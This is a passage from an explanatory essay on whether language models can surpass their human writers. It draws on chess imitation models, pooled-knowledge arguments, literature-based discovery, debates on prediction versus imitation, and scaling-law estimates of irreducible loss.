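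### Smaller gains from stronger players

Maia is a useful second test of the vote because, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains, each network plays the move it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead. Anderson and colleagues report that every version plays at a higher level than the games it was trained on. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

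The networks' public ratings support this only for the weakest version. Lichess has listed the 1100 version at 1459 in blitz (games of a few minutes), roughly 300 points above the players it learned from, but the 1900 version at 1686, more than 200 points below those it learned from. This resembles the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the models with weaker teachers gained more.

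A larger study supports the same point at higher levels of play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million human blitz games, this time including the players' ratings. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. To find how well the network could play by itself at most, they set its rating to 2500 and had it always play the move it assigned the highest probability. If the vote worked at this level, Allie should have played better than a 2500-rated player, but it performed at 2260 against opponents rated around 2500 and lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

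So the network did not reach the level of the strong players in its data. More parameters would probably not have helped much, because doubling the network's size had only a small effect on how well it predicted human moves. Search, a procedure that plays out possible continuations before choosing a move, did help. With an average of about 50 continuations per move, and more in positions where people would think for longer, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 against the 2500-rated players. The search used only Allie's own predictions of human moves and of who would win, so the improvement did not come from training on a stronger chess program.

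This may explain why the vote helps strong players less. Many of a weak player's mistakes are careless, and a vote can remove those. Strong players win partly by calculating ahead, and a network that chooses a move in one step can't do that by averaging first impressions. Even with search, Allie only matched the players it faced. The best human players are rated around 3000, so Allie did not beat the best person in its data.

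These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. The version of Allie that performed at 2260 against strong players performed at only 1799 against players rated around 1100, with the same network and settings. The 1900 version of Maia, listed at 1686 on its own page, performed at 2138 against 2500-rated players in the Allie study. These gaps are about as large as the 450 points by which Zhang and colleagues' 1000 model surpassed the players it learned from. Their comparison between temperatures is more reliable than their comparison with human ratings, because the model faced the same Stockfish levels each time. Games against 1000-rated people would have been more convincing still.

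Real networks also depart from the theory at temperature 1. An ideal predictor that samples its moves should play exactly as well as the people it imitates, but Allie performed at only 2136 against players rated 2500 when it sampled at their level. Hsueh and Ikeda studied a network that imitates human players of the board game Go, and found that an intermediate temperature matched the intended strength better than either sampling at temperature 1 or always taking the most likely move. A likely reason is that an imperfect network gives some probability to bad moves that nobody at that level would play. Some of the errors that a low temperature removes may therefore be the network's own rather than the players'.

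### Imagining a wiser person

The vote can only produce an answer that somebody is already inclined to give. Sutskever proposes asking the model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. If that works, the model could give an answer that nobody is already inclined to give.

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked where the insight would come from. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict what people write, a model has to learn what produces their writing, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Once it understands how those characteristics lead to behaviour, it should be able to predict a person with a new combination of them, including one with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

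The first half of the argument has some support. Karvonen's chess model, for instance, learned to estimate players' strength without ever seeing a rating. The last step is difficult because knowing that a person is wiser than everyone else is different from knowing what that person would say. Suppose that players rated 1000 look one move ahead, those rated 1500 look two, and those rated 2000 look three. A model could infer that a player rated 2500 would look four moves ahead, but to produce that player's moves it would have to look four moves ahead itself, which training on the weaker players never required it to do.

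Pretraining also gives the model no feedback on its guess, because nobody wiser than all writers has written any text. Ordinary authors have, however, written about very wise people, as in novels with brilliant detectives. A faithful predictor that reads "the wisest person who ever lived was asked about this and replied" should predict what one of those authors would write next, which is an ordinary writer's idea of wisdom. Avoiding this would require a prompt that makes the model treat the wise person as real, or further training that changes how the model responds to such a request.

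The argument therefore needs evidence that a model can outperform its best examples when someone asks for more skill. Zhang and colleagues point to a promising case outside language, a 2021 system called Decision Transformer. It learns from recorded attempts at a task, each marked with how well it went. A user can then ask for a better result than any recorded attempt achieved, and according to Zhang and colleagues the system can deliver it. This is the closest thing to what Sutskever describes. However, ordinary text rarely comes with a score. A system could also beat every complete attempt by combining good parts of different attempts, without being better than its examples at any single step.

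Chess models with an adjustable rating offer a more direct way to look for extrapolation. Not all of them allow it. The version of Maia that Jiao and colleagues studied has 11 rating categories, and the highest is simply "2000 and above". But its successor Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, represents a rating k as a point on a straight line between two learned lists of numbers:

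eₖ = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The weak end stands for a rating of 0 and the strong end for 5000, far above any human. The formula therefore lets a user ask for a player rated 4000, but it is unclear whether the network would respond sensibly. Monroe and colleagues measure how often the model predicts the move a person actually played (57.1% for the largest version), which can't be done at 4000 because no person has that rating.

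Such controls work well between the skill levels in the data. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represented individual chess players as lists of numbers and blended 100 weak players with 100 strong ones. The blended players had skill levels in between. This is evidence that skill can vary smoothly inside a model, but it is interpolation, since no blend surpassed the stronger player of the pair.

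A rating control can also change how the network computes, not just its style. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied Maia-3's rating from 700 to 2500 while leaving the network unchanged. Litman disabled attention heads, which are small components of the network, one at a time and recorded how much each mattered for a given move. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered were on average deeper in the network. For forks (moves that attack two pieces at once), the average depth increased at each of the 18 steps in rating. The total increase was between 0.52 and 0.88 of a layer, in a network with eight layers.

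This is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, since it shows that asking for more skill makes the network use more of its later processing. But the effect shrinks as the rating rises. For forks by a rook, the average depth rose by 0.11 of a layer between ratings of 700 and 800, and by only 0.01 between 2400 and 2500. If that trend continues, asking for 3500 would change the depth very little. Litman did not test ratings above 2500, and depth is not the same as playing strength.

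More direct evidence, from the strongest human players, counts against extrapolation. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested how well Maia-3 predicts elite players' moves and whether adding Stockfish's analysis of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves helps. The analysis reduced prediction loss by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 11.9% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 21.9% for those above 3000. It helped especially when the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided it. Carlson concludes that at this level the model's rating control "loses its grounding" and that calculation makes the difference.

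Maia-3 thus starts to fall behind while there are still human players to imitate, so it is hard to believe that setting the same control to 4000 would produce a superhuman player. The top group has only 105 players, and elite games are scarce in the training data. A model trained on more of them might stay accurate up to higher ratings. But Sutskever's argument requires a model to extrapolate to levels where there are no examples at all, and Maia-3's difficulty where examples are rare counts against that.

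Chess networks may still be an unfair test. They usually have to choose a move in one step, whereas a language model can write out its reasoning. In the same interview, Sutskever said that language models are bad at reasoning in several steps when they can't think out loud and quite good when they can. If a wise person differs from an ordinary one mostly in having the patience to consider more alternatives and check each step, a model could imitate ordinary steps and take more of them. Allie's improvement with search is a chess example. Extrapolation looks much less plausible where greater ability depends on an idea that none of the writers has had.

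A good experiment would train a model on games by players rated up to 1500, with their ratings visible, then have it play at 1500, 1700 and 2000, always choosing its most likely move. Because the voting effect would be present at every setting, any improvement above the 1500 setting would have to come from extrapolation. If the model's strength levelled off or fell beyond that setting, that would count against Sutskever's argument, at least for chess. None of these chess studies ran this comparison. Such an experiment would need a low rating limit or carefully checked data, because Carlson found that computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least 76% of the unfiltered data from players above 3000. A model that learned from those games could play superhuman chess at a high setting just by imitating a machine.

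## Can a model go beyond what its writers jointly know?

The answer depends on what "jointly know" means. In a narrow sense, the writers jointly know only the facts that at least one of them knows. In a wide sense, they also know whatever follows from combining those facts. For the three doctors, the limit is 75 patients in the narrow sense and 90 in the wide sense, in which they also confer. A model that diagnosed 80 would exceed the pooled-knowledge ceiling in the narrow sense but not in the wide one.

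To reach 75, a model only has to answer each question as the right specialist would, which takes no new knowledge. To go further, it has to combine facts from different people. Small experiments show that imitation can also produce some of these combinations. In practice, the hard part has been finding which of the countless possible combinations are worth making.

### Choosing the right specialist

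A vote among the writers can help a model choose the right answer. In Proposition 4, Zhang and colleagues suppose that each expert is always right in one field and answers at random in every other. Take two such experts with different fields, and questions with ten possible answers. In the first expert's field, the right answer gets 50% probability from that expert and another 5% from the second expert's random picks, while each wrong answer gets 5%. A model that takes the most likely answer is therefore right every time in both fields, while each expert averages only 55% on a test split evenly between the fields. Zhang and colleagues state that the model beats every expert at a low enough temperature, as long as the test covers at least two fields.

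As in any such vote, a myth that most of the experts shared would still win.

Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone writes equally often about everything. For two experts a and b, let r be an expert's expected score on question x, and let g be the probability that this expert wrote the text in which the question appears. Their Theorem 2.1 says that a model sampling at temperature 1 can beat both experts only if

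E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. The product is positive when the better expert is also the likelier author, and negative when the worse expert is. If both are always equally likely, the second bracket is zero and the condition fails. That is the case in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, where the model needed a low temperature to get past its best writer.

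Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a legal question, the model answers like the lawyer nine times out of ten and like the cryptographer once, so its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The same calculation applies to cryptography, so the model is right 82% of the time in both fields, while each person averages 50% over the two. The best-writer ceiling therefore fails on any test that covers both fields evenly, even though the model has no information beyond what the two people know. The lawyer still scores 8 points higher than the model on law alone.

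The result depends on who does the writing:

| Share of each field's text written by its specialist | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% |

Below 50%, the model does worse than either person. Cunningham suggests this could happen with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them. Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know.

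The condition in Theorem 2.1 is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both fields, the cryptographer were right 10% of the time, and the lawyer wrote 90% of everything, the expression would equal 0.64, which satisfies the condition. But the model would score 82%, below the lawyer's 90%. A model can beat both people this way only if each of them is better than the other at something.

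Abreu and colleagues also tested selection in their invented world. They divided its facts into 5,000 topics, and each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, spread unevenly across the topics. With enough experts, the model got nearly every fact right, and it did better the more the experts kept to topics they knew. The experts' false beliefs were random, as in the earlier voting experiment, so some of this accuracy may come from errors cancelling out. The experiment doesn't show how well selection alone would work when most people share a misconception.

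### Combining facts that no one person holds

Cunningham's 2023 model of imitation shows how a computer could answer a question that none of its writers can. The model treats a question as a list of features, each either on or off. The answer is a sum that adds a feature's weight when the feature is on and subtracts it when the feature is off. People observe the answers to some questions and write them down, and the computer fits the same kind of sum to what they wrote.

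One of Cunningham's examples has three switches (the numbers here are invented). Two people have each seen an answer of 8 with all three on. One has also seen 4 with only the second off, and the other has seen 6 with only the third off. Neither can say what happens when the second and third are both off, because each has seen only one of them change. A model trained on both people's notes can work out that the answer is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

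The computer gets this right only because the effects add up. If the switches interacted, its answer of 2 could be badly wrong. The result also depends on the two people writing down little beyond what they saw. If they filled their notes with guesses about every other combination, Cunningham expects that the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person had observed.

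Cunningham calls this mechanism interpolation. It is one of three that could let an imitator beat the best human on each question, along with better prior assumptions and the use of people's tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham couldn't name a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could. One candidate was translating between two languages when no one speaks both, but Cunningham knew of no confirmation that models could do it.

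Abreu and colleagues directly tested whether a model can combine what different experts know. Each simulated expert now knew a single topic and wrote only true statements about it. Answering a test question took two steps, each relying on a different expert's knowledge. For example, a question might ask which award a certain work's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on the experts' paragraphs and on up to 80,000 two-step questions with answers. Each of those questions stayed within one expert's topic, so the model never trained on a question that crossed topics.

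| Method | Accuracy on questions that cross topics |
|---|---|
| Baseline from simple shortcuts | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model writes the intermediate answer first | Over 60% |

The model was nearly perfect on the single facts, so it knew both facts needed for almost every answer, but it still failed about two-thirds of the time. Even its 34% success rate may overstate how often it combined the facts, because a program that always gives the most common answer of the right type gets a fair number right.

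Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better results. A network could memorise each two-step answer separately, or it could store each single fact once and learn to chain them. Chaining takes less storage once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than some fixed overhead. They argue that a learner biased towards simple solutions would then learn to chain. Their world has about 54,500 facts, so 80,000 examples should have been enough unless the overhead was large. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, but the network never came close to chaining reliably. Their preliminary experiments suggested that a larger network would help only a little.

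Writing down the intermediate answer helped far more. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns combination back into selection, because once the screenwriter's name is written down, some expert could have answered the remaining question. The model had seen this format in training, so it did not devise the method itself. Still, the result suggests that what a network can combine without writing out intermediate steps is a poor guide to what it can work out when it writes them down. A long chain of steps can lead to a conclusion no writer has reached, even if each step is one that some writer could have taken.

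Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture the discovery of new skills. Their questions also make research look easier than it is, because each one specifies which facts to connect, and a researcher usually has to find that out.

### A discovery hidden in two literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, compared the titles of published papers and found a medical hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for this kind of search, explains the reasoning. A few reports on Raynaud's patients described unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Other papers, whose titles never mentioned Raynaud's, showed that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, the two groups of papers implied that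 fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a second link, through the clumping of blood platelets, and notes that Swanson did the comparison by hand. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that the knowledge stays undiscovered because researchers in the two fields are unaware of each other. Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

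This goes beyond the facts that at least one writer knew. It stays within the wide version of the pooled-knowledge ceiling, since a Raynaud's specialist and a fish-oil researcher could probably have worked it out together, though they had no reason to talk to each other. A language model trained on both literatures doesn't depend on that conversation taking place.

A model does need some way to tell good links from bad ones. In 2004 *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* described a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything connected to it through shared terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their strength. When the program started from migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th on the same measures. According to the paper, Swanson had not made these discoveries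 through this kind of open-ended search. Some of the links ranked above fish oil may also have been valuable, but someone would have had to check them, and the literature implies far more hypotheses than anyone can test.

### Why had models made so few connections?

In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Swanson did something very close to this after reading much less.

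Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries, and said the models knew enough but their skill was "not quite high enough" to combine what they knew. Amodei expected this to change soon, especially in biology, where discoveries depend more on knowing many things than on finding a formula. But Amodei admitted to having no real answer for why so much knowledge hadn't already given the models an advantage.

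*Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes a simpler reply. Its author had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked for them. By 2025 the author was less sure, and reported that Patel had still not heard a good answer. The two-step experiment gives both replies some support. Its small model often couldn't combine two facts it had, as Amodei's answer would suggest, but it did much better with a format that drew out the intermediate step.

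Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* expands on the idea that nobody had asked the model. People keep thinking in the background about what they have read, and sometimes they notice a connection. A model computes only when someone prompts it. Its network is also frozen after training, so it can't build on its own earlier thoughts, and Gwern knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who produced a major new idea. Gwern proposes a loop in which a program draws two random facts from a store, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second model judges the result. The program saves the good ideas so that later draws can build on them.

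Gwern describes the loop without testing it, and expects it to be expensive because nearly all pairs are useless and 100,000 concepts make about 5 billion pairs. Gwern's rough upper bound is 20 times the normal cost of running a model, which few users would pay for an occasional insight. This plausibly explains why nobody had stumbled on such discoveries in ordinary chats. The loop also depends on ideas being easier to judge than to have, but the fish-oil ranking suggests that judging them is hard too.

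In early 2025, close observers still disagreed about whether models had produced even one new scientific insight. Cole Wyeth thought models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but couldn't do novel research. Abram Demski found it plausible that they had produced new insights, and asked for examples. A correct answer proves little if it may have been in the training data. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) raises this problem for high exam scores, which may only reflect questions the model was trained on.

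In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look into problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten of them. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems, but Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. At least one writer already knew each solution, so the result did not challenge even the narrow version of the ceiling. The search was still useful, because Bloom had missed those papers.

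Since then, models have produced results that nobody had published, including the AI proofs of 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery up to August and found a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities, a likely one for mathematics, and no clear one for algorithm optimisation. Patel's observation that models had discovered nothing was therefore out of date about three years after the interview with Amodei.

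METR suggests that the change may have come from training models against the real world instead of on human-generated data. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, similarly distinguishes models trained to match human judgement, which mainly share existing knowledge and rarely get past the limits of human expertise, from models trained against checkable results, which may extend those limits. On factual questions, Cunningham thinks that a model stops improving once it has collected the documented facts, and that only new facts can improve it further.

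If this is right, the pooled-knowledge ceiling was a fair description of models that mostly imitated. But the newer models differ from the older ones in other ways, such as size and the amount of reasoning they write out, and METR's counts can't separate these causes. The counts also come from areas where results are relatively easy to check. Patel asked about cures, which METR doesn't count, so the record doesn't show whether models have become good at the kind of discovery Swanson made.

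### Recombining and creating

Jeremy Howard, whose work in 2018 helped establish the current way of training language models, is more sceptical of their successes. In a podcast interview in early 2026, he said that models are quite good at the kind of creativity that consists of putting remembered things together, but bad at moving outside the range of their training data (researchers call this going "out of distribution"). He runs into this daily when doing research with them. A model that has been very clever suddenly fails to understand the most basic premises.

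Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write one in Rust without access to the source code of existing compilers. Howard regards the result as a change of style, because the training data contained plenty of Rust and many copies of LLVM, the widely used compiler software that Chris Lattner created. Lattner had come to see one of LLVM's design choices as a mistake, and Howard says Claude's is the only other compiler that has it. Howard had also heard from mathematicians that the models' solutions to Erdős problems came from combining closely related results.

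The shared mistake is good evidence that Claude reproduced part of LLVM's design, since a programmer working from first principles would be unlikely to repeat it. It doesn't show how much of the rest Claude worked out for itself. Howard's broader claim is harder to assess, because "inside the training distribution" can be defined very broadly. If it covers everything people have written and anything someone could make by recombining those texts, however abstractly, it is hard to say what it leaves out. Most human inventions would be inside it too. After any failure, a critic can say that the task must have been outside the distribution, but this explains nothing unless the critic can predict which tasks will fail.

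The sudden failures that Howard describes could also be caused by missing information. A model usually has little information about the user's project, including what the user has already tried and why it didn't work. A long and careful briefing should fix many of the failures if this is the cause, but should help much less if the task is beyond what the model can extrapolate to. Some heavy users report large gains from such briefings, which favours missing information as the explanation for at least some of the failures.

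Howard's view can be tested once someone defines in advance what counts as "outside". If it means any question not in the training data, the two-step experiment already refutes the view, because the model had seen none of the test questions and still got over 60% of them right with written reasoning. A more demanding test makes small changes to a familiar task. Melanie Mitchell and collaborators altered the alphabet used in letter-string puzzles and found weaknesses in the models they tested, which supports Howard's view, at least for those models.

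Combining existing ideas is different from supplying a missing one. Suppose a problem needs five ideas, and people have published four. Solving it requires recognising that the four belong together and inventing the fifth. Once somebody publishes the fifth, others only have to combine them, which may be why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time. Researchers could train a model on text from before the fifth idea appeared and see whether it solves the problem. They would have to choose the problem carefully, because many that look new are versions of textbook problems. Cunningham notes that this makes models hard to test, since a reasonably capable one will recognise the textbook problem and apply the standard method.

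Even this boundary is not sharp, because the fifth idea may itself be a combination of smaller ones. Nothing people knew in 30,000 BC contained the design of a microchip, but their descendants developed one by building on one another's results. Models that keep and build on their own results might also get far by recombining ideas, whereas a frozen model that starts afresh with every prompt is at a disadvantage. On this view, Howard has identified a real weakness in how far models can get from what they have read, but that distance can grow.

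The wide version of the pooled-knowledge ceiling can be stretched in the same way as Howard's "distribution". Every theorem follows from axioms and definitions that mathematicians have already written down, so if the writers may combine what they know without limit, no proof, however surprising, could go beyond their joint knowledge. The ceiling is therefore a real limit in mathematics only if the writers are allowed no more than a modest amount of work, and a long enough chain of ordinary steps can then exceed it. Medical conclusions, by contrast, depend on facts that reasoning cannot supply. Swanson could infer from the two literatures he compared that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but finding out whether it does requires giving it to patients.

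## How much can be inferred from text at all?

It may be possible to infer far more from text than people know, because text often records things that its writers did not have to work out. Yudkowsky's *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting that line gets 8633 first and has to factor it to give 89 a high probability. The simplest method takes up to 24 trial divisions, compared with the writer's one multiplication, and each extra digit in the primes increases the number of candidates almost tenfold. With very large primes, predicting the line becomes impractical even though it is still easy to write.

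Text about the world is also harder to predict than to write. A chemist can report that a reaction yielded 41% just by reading a scale, but predicting that figure takes a good understanding of the reaction. Yudkowsky points to the results sections of scientific papers, and to news stories whose outcomes perhaps nobody could have predicted. Even foreseeing which mistake someone will make takes more insight than making it. Training a model to predict text therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached the level of the people who wrote the text.

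The pseudonymous writer janus had already stated the limit in general terms in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A dataset contains many "trajectories" (roughly, single performances), and janus argues that the most a model can learn from them is set by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than by the most capable one. Conditional structure means how some things depend on others, such as how a patient's recovery depends on the dose of a drug. If a hundred hospitals each publish a few cases, the reports together can reveal that relationship even if no single report states it. This limit is close to the inferable-from-text ceiling, though janus adds that the knowledge may be hard to extract.

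### A hard task and a skilled model

Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that human intelligence is not the upper limit for predicting internet text, but rejected much of the reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also make predictions, in their case about sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. The physicists who found the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. In Kulveit's view, Yudkowsky was comparing text prediction done perfectly with being human done tolerably well.

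Kulveit's other objection, which matters more for the ceiling, is that we can infer little about what a trained system will be able to do from what its training would reward. Some people try hard to predict lottery numbers, but their effort isn't evidence that they can. A network has limited computing power, so it should use that power where it reduces the loss most. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that gives 20% probability to the nonsense word a person is about to make up. Kulveit thought such a mind would need so much data and computation that we can learn nothing about real systems from it.

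Yudkowsky replied that the post was aimed at a narrower argument, that a model trained to imitate humans has no use for abilities humans lack. Kulveit agreed that this argument is wrong. What can be learned from text can exceed what its writer could do, as the prime list shows, but how much of it a particular network learns depends on the network's size and design and on the amount of text and computation used in training. A network that can't factor large numbers will spread its predictions over many possible primes, have a high loss on those few tokens, and improve elsewhere. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason for believing in the best-writer ceiling, but it isn't evidence that any model has passed that ceiling.

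### The part of the loss that never goes away

Researchers can estimate how far models are from perfect prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If the network and the text were unlimited, both terms would vanish and only E, the irreducible loss, would remain.

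Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, with the loss measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and found that the published values fit it badly. They estimated E at about 1.82 from the reconstructed data.

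For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, E makes up 87% of the predicted loss under the original formula and 92% under the refit. E measures how unpredictable the text is, which has no fixed relation to anyone's skill, so these figures don't show that language models had covered about nine-tenths of the distance to perfection by 2022. In a file of fair coin tosses, E is 1 bit per toss, and a child who says "fifty-fifty" every time predicts as well as anything could. In the list of primes, the product determines the factors, so they add nothing to E, but predicting them may be beyond every human.

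E also depends on what the predictor gets to see. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, identifies it with the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty that remains about an output Y for someone who has seen the input X. Majumdar then defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the original uncertainty that the input removes:

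R* = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

Suppose that viral and bacterial infections are equally common, and that every patient description makes one of them 70% likely. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.88, so R* is only 12%, although a doctor who always picks the likelier diagnosis is right 70% of the time. The ceiling therefore measures information, not test accuracy. Majumdar classifies the remaining gap, here 88%, by cause. Some of it is information that exists but is missing from the input, which in diagnosis more tests could supply. In creative writing, part of the gap is a matter of taste, and no further information would close it. Formal proofs and arithmetic have no gap, so R* is 100%, however hard the problem.

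### Why beating people at prediction did not make models experts

Models overtook people at predicting the next token long before they could compete with experts. GPT-3 was far from being a good doctor or programmer, but it did better than people in both experiments in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). In the first, people correctly guessed the next token in passages from the web about 29% of the time, and GPT-3 about 49%. In the second, which measured the probabilities people gave to possible continuations, they did worse than even small versions of GPT-3.

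The training loss counts every token equally. Many tokens reflect choices such as "but" or "however", and a model that has read billions of sentences has had far more practice at guessing these than any person. Expertise affects few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult medical judgement, and a model goes from giving the right answer 50% probability to near certainty. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by 0.69 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007 nats.

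Both fits above put Chinchilla's loss at least 0.15 nats above the irreducible loss, which leaves room for more than 200 improvements of the size discussed earlier. A small remaining gap in loss can therefore correspond to a large gap in ability, and the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted does not show which abilities a model gains as its loss falls.

### Does text determine the world?

A model with a low loss might also remain ignorant of the world, if very different worlds could have produced the same text. Bender and Koller argued for a strong version of this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but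 when the other person faces an angry bear with only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and something outside it.

However, the octopus has less to learn from than a language model does. It has read only two people's chat, which may never have mentioned bears. A large collection of text contains hunting manuals, accident reports and physics lessons, from which an ideal reasoner could work out what a person attacked by a bear should do with sticks. The reasoner might still not understand "stick" in Bender and Koller's sense, but the ceiling concerns how well it does on a task.

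Some information cannot be inferred from a given text. A complete table of distances between islands fixes their layout, but fits the mirror image of the map equally well. Somebody who has only this table can say how far a boat must travel from one island to another, but not whether it should turn left or right at the third. Other text may supply the missing fact. If none does, reasoning cannot recover it, though whether this matters depends on the question.

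Bender and Koller had also argued that a system trained only on computer programs, without their inputs and outputs, could not learn to run them. But real code often contains assertions, such as a line stating that add(2, 2) equals 4. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied a learner that can check whether any two expressions are equal in a given context. They proved that if every expression means the same thing wherever it appears, the learner can reproduce all the equality relations between them. If meaning can vary with context, as when an earlier line sets the value of x, then for some languages no algorithm can do this.

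This worst-case result shows that assertions aren't enough for some possible languages, but not that they fail for English or Python. Ordinary text also offers other clues. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses the fact that people usually avoid saying what they have already implied. After "I have two dogs", a speaker has about as little reason to add "I have a dog" as to say "I have a dog" twice. The paper proves that a perfect model of text by such speakers contains enough information to tell which sentences follow from which.

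When Merrill and colleagues tried the test on natural text in 2024, it identified which sentences follow from which at well above chance, but only after they reversed its direction. The reversal was probably needed because people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes. Word patterns therefore carry information about meaning, even though the assumptions behind the proof do not hold for real speakers.

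### Inferring what no document states

More direct evidence comes from models that had to infer a fact their training documents didn't state. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and one identified only by a code number. One distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second leaves two possible points, and a third usually identifies the right one. No document said that the city was Paris, but the trained model could name it and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there.

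The researchers found similar results with other hidden facts. A model trained on the results of single coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. A model trained on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could write down f and compute its inverse. The models did this without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, so the inference must have happened during training or inside the network as they answered.

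These experiments show that a model can do more than repeat what some document contains, but not that it will find everything the documents jointly imply. The models were unreliable, especially GPT-3.5 and especially on complicated structures. They also had help from pretraining, which had taught them where the known cities are and what Paris is. Identifying Paris from a set of clues is easier than forming an idea that appears nowhere in the text.

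### Implied by the text, but too expensive to work out

The ideal reasoner has unlimited time, and classical information theory makes the same assumption about its observer. On that assumption, a list of primes and their products contains the same information in either order. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask what an observer with limited computing power can learn. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

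|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second part is what still looks random to this observer. The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity" of the data, which is the amount of structure that the observer can usefully learn from it.

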